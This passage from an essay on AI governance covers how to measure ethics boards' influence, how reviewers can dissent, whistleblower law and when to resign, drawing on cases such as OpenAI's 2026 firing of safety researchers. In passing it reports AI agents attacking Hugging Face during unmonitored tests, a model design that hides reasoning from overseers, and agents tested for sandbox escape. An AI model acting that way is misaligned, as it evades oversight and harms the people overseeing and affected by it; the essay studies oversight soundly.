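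Review at the end of a project seems to change less. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers among nearly 48,000 submissions. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 that later reappeared in public. They compared the submitted and public versions of each paper by hand.

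- In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern.
- In 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by discussing harms at greater length.
- In 76, or 17%, they had changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or obtaining consent.

Nishi and colleagues read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected and the reviewers had no more influence. The next reviewers may never hear of the original concern.

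The 17% does not measure the flags' effect, because some of those authors may have changed their methods for other reasons and some flags may have been mistaken. The study also leaves out papers the conference accepted and projects their authors abandoned, perhaps because of a flag. But it compares what people did with what they had said, which the Stanford survey could not do. Timing probably explains part of the problem, since authors have already collected their data and run their experiments by the time a paper is flagged. One Stanford interviewee was in the same position and could not act on the panel's advice about data collection.

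### A police force's ethics committee

Researchers have studied the influence of only a few ethics committees on working AI systems. One of these committees is in the West Midlands, the region around Birmingham in England. The elected police and crime commissioner and the police force set it up in 2019 to advise on tools that the force's data analysts build. The committee meets quarterly, publishes most of its papers and has no power to stop a project.

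*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is based on 26 interviews, the committee's minutes and an examination of two of the force's tools. Marion Oswald, who led the project, also chairs the committee, though Northumbria University says that other members of the team did the interviews and analysis. She had already written about the committee as a kind of "observing participant" in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022).

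The committee's clearest success involved a model meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Its developers put its accuracy at 54%, and committee members repeatedly told them this was too low. The project's backers shelved it, partly for that reason. They also found an error in the code, and the true accuracy was much lower. If the force had used the model, officers might have knocked on many innocent people's doors. This is stronger evidence of avoided harm than a favourable survey, although it is a single case and the committee was not the only cause.

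The committee also persuaded the analysts to change a model that estimates whether known offenders will go on to more harmful crimes. The analysts removed records of stops and searches in which officers had found nothing, because these might have reflected biased policing. A police interviewee said that removing data had not made the model less accurate.

The same model later became an example of how an honest committee can miss a problem. In an evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022, its accuracy was 92% but its precision was only 38%, meaning that 62% of its predictions of serious harm were wrong. Accuracy can be high despite low precision because few offenders go on to commit such crimes. If about 54 of every 1,000 do so, a model with these results would flag roughly 107 people, about 41 of them correctly. The minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall in precision,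 but they are not a full transcript, so somebody may have raised it. The analysts were already rebuilding the model, and offender managers made little use of it, which limited the damage it could do.

Interviewees disagreed about the committee's influence. One member thought the analysts' revisions did not necessarily address the problems, while a police representative complained that finished tools sat unused because people were waiting for the committee's permission. Oswald and colleagues could not settle this from the documents, because no public record systematically shows whether the force followed each recommendation.

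The committee has since become an ethics panel with a wider remit. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes changes to a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers they were not talking to a person, and redesigned the system so callers could bypass it. These are changes to the service itself, but the panel is reporting on its own work and gives no figures for callers' experience before and after.

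In late 2025 the force made a serious AI error despite having this panel. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of local agencies, followed the force's advice and banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in the city. That advice relied partly on an intelligence report that mentioned a match that had never taken place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the false claim came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI only weeks earlier, and senior officers later wrongly told members of Parliament that they had not used any. One failure does not show that the panel is useless, but it shows that a panel can ask about the right subject in time and still not prevent an error. The panel's good influence on analysts may not extend to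 an officer who uses an AI assistant.

### Medical research committees and a fake study

IRBs have decades more experience than AI boards, so they should be easier to evaluate, but most studies have measured their consistency. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues followed one low-risk study through review at 43 US veterans' clinics. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

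Such variation means that approval depends partly on which board reviews the project. Local conditions could account for some of the differences, but they can hardly explain why the same project needed no review in one place and was judged too dangerous in another. The study cannot show which boards were right, or whether their decisions made any patient safer.

*Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports a more direct test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. They wrote a study proposal with features that federal guidance associates with significant risk, then sent it to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it on safety grounds. The third approved it without checking the information and described it as "probably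 very safe". GAO also created a fictitious IRB, and a real research company asked it to approve a human trial.

This test measured whether a board catches a proposal that the investigators know to be bad, which most studies leave out. In the terms of the Bayes example, it estimates u, the share of unsafe proposals that boards approve. It revealed a serious weakness in the system, but one approval in three is compatible with almost any true rate, from about 1% to 91%. The test also included no good proposal, so a board that refused everything would have passed.

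Abbott and Grady (2011) examined 43 studies for *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* and found plenty about boards' procedures and inconsistency, but very little about how well they protect people. In 2025, several of the ESR's leaders wrote in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that strong evidence of protection was still lacking. They were arguing for alternatives such as their own program, so they had some reason to stress IRBs' weaknesses. They also admitted that their own process could turn into an "ethics checklist" as it grows.

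### Meta's answers to its Oversight Board

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, so its response to the board's non-binding recommendations is a better test of influence. In its annual report for 2024, the board said it had made more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and that Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of them.

That is far better than no response, but the 74% counts unfinished changes along with finished ones, and it gives a clearer definition in the rulebook the same weight as a costly redesign. The board separately tracks cases in which Meta says it has acted, or was already doing what the board asked, but has published nothing to prove it. The 74% therefore mostly measures changes in rules and procedures.

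Some recommendations have measurably changed users' behaviour. At the board's suggestion, Meta began warning people that a post might break its rules and giving them the chance to delete it. The board reports that over 12 weeks in 2023, Meta sent these warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and that people deleted their posts over 20% of the time. Whether the deletions reduced harm depends on what the posts said and whether Meta would have removed them anyway.

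A company can also follow much of its board's advice and still leave the board out of the most important decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and had published no prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The changes would not have appeared in a list of accepted recommendations, because nobody had asked the board for a recommendation on them.

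### Signs of a working board

The most useful sign of a working board is a difference between the system a team first proposed and the one it released, ideally shown in dated documents. Outsiders should ask whether the team changed the system or only its description. The categories that Nishi and colleagues used would suit an AI company well. If a board reviewed 30 models and the teams altered only the wording of their reports, the board probably had little effect. A team could deliberately leave in an easy fault for the board to find, so large changes to projects that executives cared about are more persuasive than many small ones.

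Refusals are weaker evidence that a board is working than people tend to think, since an indiscriminate board also refuses a few proposals. An outsider should ask what the company gave up because of each refusal, what reasons the board gave, and whether the company complied. Refusing a minor experiment that nobody wanted proves very little. A board may have no refusals because teams withdrew bad proposals as soon as they saw its questions, so it should record withdrawals and major revisions alongside its formal verdicts.

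The company should publish a list of the board's advisory recommendations, showing how it answered each one, what it did and when. Oswald and colleagues recommended similar records for the West Midlands, along with a clear procedure for bringing tools back to the committee once they are in use. A reasoned refusal on this list can be a better sign than a vague acceptance such as "We will take this into account." For example, a company that tells its board a proposed filter would block 30% of legitimate medical questions has evidently tested the idea.

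Errors found after approval are the hardest sign to collect, but they come closest to measuring harm. Dawson and colleagues argue for reviewing research after it has taken place as well as before. An AI board could do this by choosing 20 of its approved systems at random each year and comparing the risks it expected with the incidents that followed. The sample should include systems with no known problems, or the board will learn only about already obvious failures. Some misses are normal, and they show which kinds of fault the board tends to overlook and whether it has got better at catching them.

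An independent body could also repeat GAO's test on a larger scale by planting known faults in some of the files a board receives. If it planted one fault in each of ten files, a board that catches 70% of faults would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least three, while one that catches 2% would have about a 0.1% chance. Ten faulty files would be enough to tell these two boards apart if the test also included sound files, so that a board could not pass by objecting to everything. The members should agree to such tests beforehand and learn the results soon afterwards, before a planted fault delays a real release.

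## Dissent inside a review process

If a board member notices a fault but keeps quiet, the board gains nothing from her observation. She may assume that her colleagues know better, or that one objection won't change a 6–1 vote. Dissent, meaning disagreement stated by someone who stays in the process, improves a board's judgement more than she probably thinks. But people will dissent only if they know how to object and what will happen to them if they do.

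### What dissent does for accuracy

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose a board has five members, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five members are right. Added together, they show that the majority is right about 84% of the time, and a larger board would do better. If four members copy the first, the board is right only 70% of the time, because all five votes reflect one member's opinion. Two copiers have the same effect, since the first member's view then always has three votes. With only one copier, the board is right about 78% of the time.

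Condorcet's result, known as the jury theorem, depends on four assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one member alone.
- The members' errors are independent.
- Each member votes for the answer she believes.

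An AI board can easily fail to meet any of these assumptions. The question "How much risk is acceptable?" has no answer that anyone can check, and experts facing a new danger may be right less often than a coin toss. The third assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because the members usually read the same file. If management's file omits the decisive test for one model in ten, and everyone who relies on the file misjudges those models, a board that relies on it can be right at most 90% of the time, however many members it has.

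The theorem also leaves out discussion, which makes members less independent but lets them share what they know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each person had different information, and the best candidate stood out only if the group pooled it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out disagreeing did significantly better, even when nobody's first choice was right. A dissenter can therefore help a board even when she is wrong, because the others have to go back to the evidence to answer her. A board can keep most of the benefits of independence and discussion by having members write down a provisional verdict before they meet.

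Some organisations try to get the same effect by assigning a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the majority whatever she thinks. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Brown and Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know what the first advocate thought, knew that the second disagreed with the case she argued, and knew that the third agreed with it. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of the devil's advocates. In a companion study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

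The third kind of advocate believed what she said but was still less effective once the group knew somebody had assigned her the role. Perhaps people take an objection seriously only when they think the speaker is risking something by making it. These were short laboratory exercises, and they measured people's thoughts and solutions rather than whether a real decision turned out well. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that an assigned critic improves decisions compared with accepting an expert's recommendation. A board whose members all agree should appoint a critic, but it should not treat her as a substitute for a member who actually disagrees.

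### Six ways to object

Most disagreements should be resolved when the dissenter asks a question and gets a good answer. If the answer is poor, she needs stronger options, each harder on her and the company than the last. The table describes a workable version of each. Few AI companies have adopted all of them.

| Means | What triggers it | Who must answer | What protects the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
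| Question | Something in the file is missing or unclear | The project team, before the vote | A rule that written questions get written answers, so that asking is routine |
| Recorded objection | The answer does not settle the point | The team, through the chair | Minutes that management cannot edit |
| Written minority opinion | The board votes the other way on a point that matters | The majority, in its own reasons, and the executive who decides | A right to attach the opinion uncut, without a name if she prefers |
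| Escalation to directors | The executive goes ahead without a real answer, or someone withheld evidence | A named director or committee, by a fixed date | A route that bypasses management, and a ban on retaliation |
| Report to a regulator | A serious danger or breach of the law that the directors have not fixed | The regulator | Whistleblower law, where it applies |
| Public statement | A grave danger, when the other routes have failed or would take too long | Nobody, although public pressure may produce an answer | Very little, apart from her own care in leaving out secrets |

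Suppose a reviewer notices that a team ran its agent for two hours to test whether it would escape a sandbox, but customers will run it for two days. When she asks why, the team says longer tests were too expensive. She has the minutes record that the test does not cover normal use. The board approves the release 6–1, and she writes a one-page dissent that gives her evidence and says 100 two-day runs without an escape would change her mind. That result would put the true escape rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the company runs the test and finds no escapes, she has no reason to go further. If the executive launches without replying, she takes her dissent to the directors.

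A dissenter can reasonably skip a step in the review process when the person who must respond at that step is hiding the evidence, or when the harm would happen before the response. Skipping a step because she expects to lose the argument is harder to defend.

Meta's Oversight Board includes minority views in its published decisions without naming the members who hold them. Readers can weigh the argument, and the company cannot tell whom to punish. Anonymity offers less protection on a small board. If only one member is an expert on cyberattacks, for example, everybody will know who wrote a dissent on that subject.

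Warnings get lost most easily between the project team and the directors. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, who cite The New York Times. If such warnings had gone automatically to the Safety and Security Committee, and not only to executives with a schedule to keep, someone with the power to halt the tests would have had to weigh speed against monitoring.

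In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets where such a route exists, and asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after it has failed.

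### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has formal procedures for staff who disagree with it. An employee can refuse to concur with a document before her managers sign it, and attach her reasons. If she disagrees with an established position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion, a written statement of how her professional judgement differs from the agency's view on a technical, legal or policy question.

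The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. A program manager checks that the filing is complete and belongs in the program.
2. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee proposes names, and one of them normally joins the panel.
3. The panel interviews her, agrees with her on a summary of the issues, and writes a report.
4. The senior manager decides, and gives her reasons in writing.
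5. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

One of the best-known filings came from Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he argued that new research on nearby faults meant an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand that shaking. The panel disagreed and thought the plant was safe. He appealed and lost in September 2014, and the agency published the file. By then he was teaching at the agency's training center.

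Peck lost, but the program worked in one sense. He got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, he kept his job, and outsiders could read both sides. The review also took more than a year, during which the reactors kept running. Another engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, raised concerns about cracks in steam generator tubes in the early 1990s. The NRC's outside advisers did not report on his concerns in full until 2001, when they found that some of his points had merit.

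Formal protection has not removed the fear of using the program. In the NRC's own 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects, some staff still expected to suffer for raising differing views, or thought they already had. A manager can punish a dissenter without dismissing her, through a mediocre appraisal or a dull assignment, and it is hard to prove that either was retaliation.

An AI company could copy most of this procedure, but not its pace. A developer that releases a model every two months needs to appoint a panel within days and reach a decision within perhaps two weeks, holding the release in the meantime if the opinion concerns a catastrophic risk. The choice of panel members would matter more than at the NRC, because every employee has some stake in the launch. One member could come from outside the company.

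### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI tried to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal,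 an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Constantin adds that Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time and that the chats used disappearing messages.

OpenAI announced that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the company's trust, but it has not given specifics. The researchers say they were told different things, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and the only reason he heard was how he communicated with METR. Nobody gave him this reason in writing, and a guard walked him out.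 Balesni says he was told he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On 8 October the three published their open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information, and argue that the article hurt their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. On the separate allegations, they write that:

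- Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood during an investigation without precedent, when internal policies "were being developed in real time".
- Balesni was working on agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

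They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people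 for raising concerns. None of these replies came from the bodies the researchers had written to.

One of the researchers' fears has not come true, because OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor in November. The central facts are still disputed. The researchers deny giving any confidential information to outsiders, while OpenAI has not disclosed what it thinks they shared or with whom. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers say the rules were changing as they worked. They have also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. In their letter of 29 October, the twenty House Democrats gave OpenAI until 13 November to say what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

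Outsiders can't tell from this whether the researchers broke the rules. Disappearing messages are suspicious in a leak inquiry, but security-minded people use them routinely, and Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation could explain contact with its staff. The missing messages may also have been the researchers' best evidence of innocence. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, including the employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit, and the possibility that a full explanation would reveal the secret it was protecting. But none of these prevented it from telling the three in writing what each had done.

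### Separating dissent from a breach of confidence

Dissent and leaking are separate acts, but cases that involve both are difficult because a company can punish an employee for the dissent and cite the leak as the reason. A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed an employee who shared the same information in the same way but supported its plans.

Suppose a company learns from its records that ten employees discussed unreleased models with outsiders in disappearing chats. Three of the ten had criticised the company's safety work, and the company dismisses only those three. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so a random choice would pick all three critics less than 1% of the time. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as the critics having shared more damaging material, but it should have to give one. Outsiders cannot make this comparison at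 OpenAI without knowing how it treated other staff. The Safety and Security Committee could, because it is entitled to information and does not answer to the executives who made the decision.

The test also protects companies. An employee who sends a model's design to a rival is not a whistleblower just because they complained about safety a month earlier. A careless safety researcher can do real harm through contacts with outsiders, and OpenAI could not reasonably exclude its critics from questioning when it investigates a suspected leak.

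Clear rules prevent most of these disputes. If a policy lists which outside groups a researcher may talk to, on what subjects and through which channels, she can follow it and the company can prove any violation. If the policy tells her to use good judgement, the company decides what that means afterwards, when it already knows whom it is judging. Cautious staff will then avoid all outsiders, including the assessors the company invited. This effect doesn't depend on the company's motives, because even if all three researchers were guilty, their colleagues still don't know what they did and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

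In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said in his defence that he had shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, Free Press Journal reports. Two and a half years later, the company was again arguing with safety researchers over what they could tell outsiders.

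A good policy would cover at least the situations that came up in 2026. It would specify who can approve sharing a document and protect anyone who relied on that approval in writing. It would require staff to keep work messages with outsiders on a channel that preserves them, which would help both investigators and innocent employees. An employee who opened something by mistake and reported it promptly would not be dismissed for the mistake. The company would have to show its evidence to a committee independent of management before dismissing a safety reviewer, though in an emergency it could suspend the reviewer's access first.

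### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has the most specific protection for AI staff in the United States. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

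The protection applies if an employee tells California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors and officers every quarter. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

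The three researchers probably qualified as covered employees. If any of them had warned a manager that unmonitorable models posed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 could protect that warning. The law would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients, and it does not cover statements to the press. A more general California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader, but it mainly protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or within the company, and many of the worst AI risks are not illegal.

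Outside reviewers have much less protection. Early versions of SB 53 would have covered contractors and advisers, but the final text protects only employees. An embedded assessor, a volunteer ethics board member or an independent trustee therefore has no claim under its retaliation rules if the company ends the arrangement after an unwelcome report. A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets anyone, including a consultant, disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, without being liable for the disclosure. A reviewer who does this could still lose her access, her contract and future invitations.

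The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and non-executive members of a company's governing bodies, as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend federal protection to independent contractors. Until a law covers them, outside reviewers need the same protections in their contracts, including an explicit right to report a grave danger to a regulator and a rule that the company cannot end the review because they did so.

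### Should a board publish its disagreements?

Some people think a board should settle its disagreements in private and publish a single position. A company can dismiss a 3–2 decision as a matter of opinion, critics can keep quoting the minority, and members who expect their words to be published may stop voicing tentative views.

The first part of this objection is right about the effect but wrong that it is bad. In Condorcet's example, if a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a unanimous verdict from the five members is right about 99% of the time, a 4–1 verdict 93%, and a 3–2 verdict 70%. A hospital told only that the board approved a model would treat every verdict as 84% reliable, the average, and so trust 3–2 verdicts too much and the rest too little. Publishing the split corrects this by weakening the 3–2 verdicts and strengthening the others.

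Guardedness is a more serious problem, and central banking provides good evidence on it. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied the same change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* and found that inexperienced members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly. They thought the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. A member of an AI board has more to fear than a central banker, since her remarks could upset a company that might later employ her.

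These studies concern transcripts, which expose half-formed questions and changes of mind. A board can keep its deliberations private and still publish its vote, its reasons and any minority opinion, because a written opinion reveals only what its author chose to include. Even then, members could bargain over wording, and a company that dislikes published dissent might appoint more agreeable people.

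Publication also opens the dissenter to scrutiny, because she has to state her objection precisely enough for others to test it. If she writes that a model will escape its sandbox in long runs and it never does in a year of use, readers can give her next opinion less weight. When a board publishes only its majority view, readers have no such record for the members who disagreed.

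## When and how reviewers should withdraw

A reviewer who has objected by every available route without result has to decide whether to stay. She loses her say in the next decision if she leaves, but staying lets the company go on telling customers that she reviews its products.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Managers listen more carefully to a critic who might leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and managers stop hearing their complaints. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where dissatisfied customers switched from the state railway to trucks. Public money kept the railway going, so its managers hardly felt the lost revenue, and they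 no longer heard from their most demanding customers.

When an unpaid adviser resigns from an AI company, the company loses no sales directly, and her objections stop. Her resignation can therefore change the company only if it leads others, such as customers, staff or a regulator, to trust the company less.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice, or objecting from within, time to work. But it can also make them stay too long. Some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in government to prevent something worse, and their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". As the war got worse, such officials became more convinced that they had to stay. A safety reviewer can reason the same way, because her seat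 seems more important as models become more dangerous, even if she has not won an argument for a year.

### Complicity

Staying can also make a reviewer partly responsible for what the company does. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing and hold that it comes in degrees. They judge how much blame it deserves by how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered or could have mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

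Most reviewers share no bad purpose with the company, so their complicity depends mainly on what they know and what they contribute. Suppose a company launches a model it knows to be dangerous and advertises that a famous professor sits on its review board. She never read the file or asked how the company used her name. She still contributed something valuable to the launch, and she could easily have learned about the danger and the advertisements. A colleague who voted against the launch and made the company stop quoting him contributed much less. Lepora and Goodin also reject the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. A contribution can count even if it proved unnecessary, provided it could have been necessary.

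Lepora and Goodin think that staying in a place where one becomes complicit can be the right choice overall and still be something to answer for. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, its perpetrators controlled refugee camps in Zaire and diverted some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other aid workers stayed to treat the sick. A reviewer who stays for good reasons should likewise keep trying to reduce her contribution to any wrongdoing, for example by having the company publish her dissent wherever it mentions her membership.

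### "Someone worse would replace me"

The usual argument for staying has three premises:

1. If I leave, someone worse will replace me, or nobody will.
2. If I stay, I can still prevent some harm.
3. Staying does less harm than it prevents.
4. Therefore I should stay.

The first premise is often true, but it can be evidence against the second. If the company would choose a more compliant successor, it probably does not want to hear objections, so it is less likely to act on hers. If it would choose someone equally good, the board loses little when she leaves beyond the time that person needs to learn the job. The premise most strongly supports staying when the company is disorganised rather than hostile, and might leave the seat empty for a year.

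The second premise relies on the reviewer's estimate of her own influence. She has reasons to overestimate it, since she may enjoy the work, the status and the access, and she remembers the meetings where people seemed to agree with her. She can check her estimate by listing the decisions she changed, then asking a colleague who doubts the board's value to review the list.

People tend to overlook the third premise because the harm is hard to see. For example, a hospital may drop its own tests of a model because a respected doctor sits on the developer's board, and that doctor will never meet the patients affected.

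Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because leaving might prevent more harm than staying. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought that a calculation of consequences leaves out the fact that, by taking the job, George would give up a commitment at the centre of his life because of what another person would otherwise do.

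A safety reviewer is in a better position than George, because her job is to prevent the harm he would be helping to produce. The objection applies to her when the board has become a sham and her real function is to reassure people. It also applies if the company asks her to sign something false, though she can often refuse without resigning.

### A simple comparison

A reviewer can set out the consequences by comparing three quantities:

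- S is the harm she expects to prevent by staying, beyond what her replacement would prevent.
- N is the harm done by lending her name to the company.
- L is the harm she expects to prevent by leaving.

She should stay if S − N is greater than L.

The following figures are illustrative. A company is about to make ten dangerous releases over a year, each of which will injure 50 people unless somebody gets it fixed, for a total of 500 injuries. A reviewer has an 8% chance of getting any one release fixed, and her replacement would have no chance, so staying would prevent 40 injuries on average (S = 40). Her name also leads some customers to skip their own checks, which causes 15 injuries. A public resignation has a 5% chance of starting an inquiry that would prevent 400 injuries, so resigning would prevent 20 on average (L = 20).

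| Her chance of fixing each release | S | S − N | L | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 40 | 25 | 20 | Stay |
| 7% | 35 | 20 | 20 | Evenly balanced |
| 6% | 30 | 15 | 20 | Leave |

A fall of two percentage points in her expected influence reverses the answer, yet she would learn very little from a year without success about which row she is in. With an 8% chance of getting each release fixed, she would still have a 43% chance of getting none of the ten fixed. With a 6% chance, it would be 54%.

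She can still use the comparison to decide what to work on. If the company agrees to print her dissent beside her name, N might fall from 15 to 5, and she should then stay even at 6%. If she has signed a contract that forbids her to explain why she left, L falls to almost nothing, and staying looks better whenever her influence is above 3%. A company can therefore make staying look reasonable by silencing reviewers who leave, which is a good reason to refuse such a clause at the start.

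A reviewer can resign publicly only once, but if she stays, she can still resign later. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear. Leaving at once makes more sense if a launch is days away and outsiders could still stop it.

### Axon's board, 2018–2022

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board no power to stop a product, but for several years it often followed the board's advice. In 2019, the board persuaded Axon not to put facial recognition on body cameras. The resigning members also credited their influence with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

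In 2021 Axon told the board it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year on the proposal (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023, *Axon's Project ION*). They considered only the use they found most persuasive, which was against an armed person. Officers in that situation often use a gun because a Taser reaches at most 25 feet, and a drone might let them use a Taser from a safe distance. The board designed a trial with strict safeguards. A human would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon. Nearly all the members also wanted local lawmakers to authorise the weapon's use first.

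The members then voted 8–4 against even this trial, a decision all twelve found difficult. The four who supported it thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in practice across some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. They pointed out that officers dismissed for misconduct often find work at another agency.

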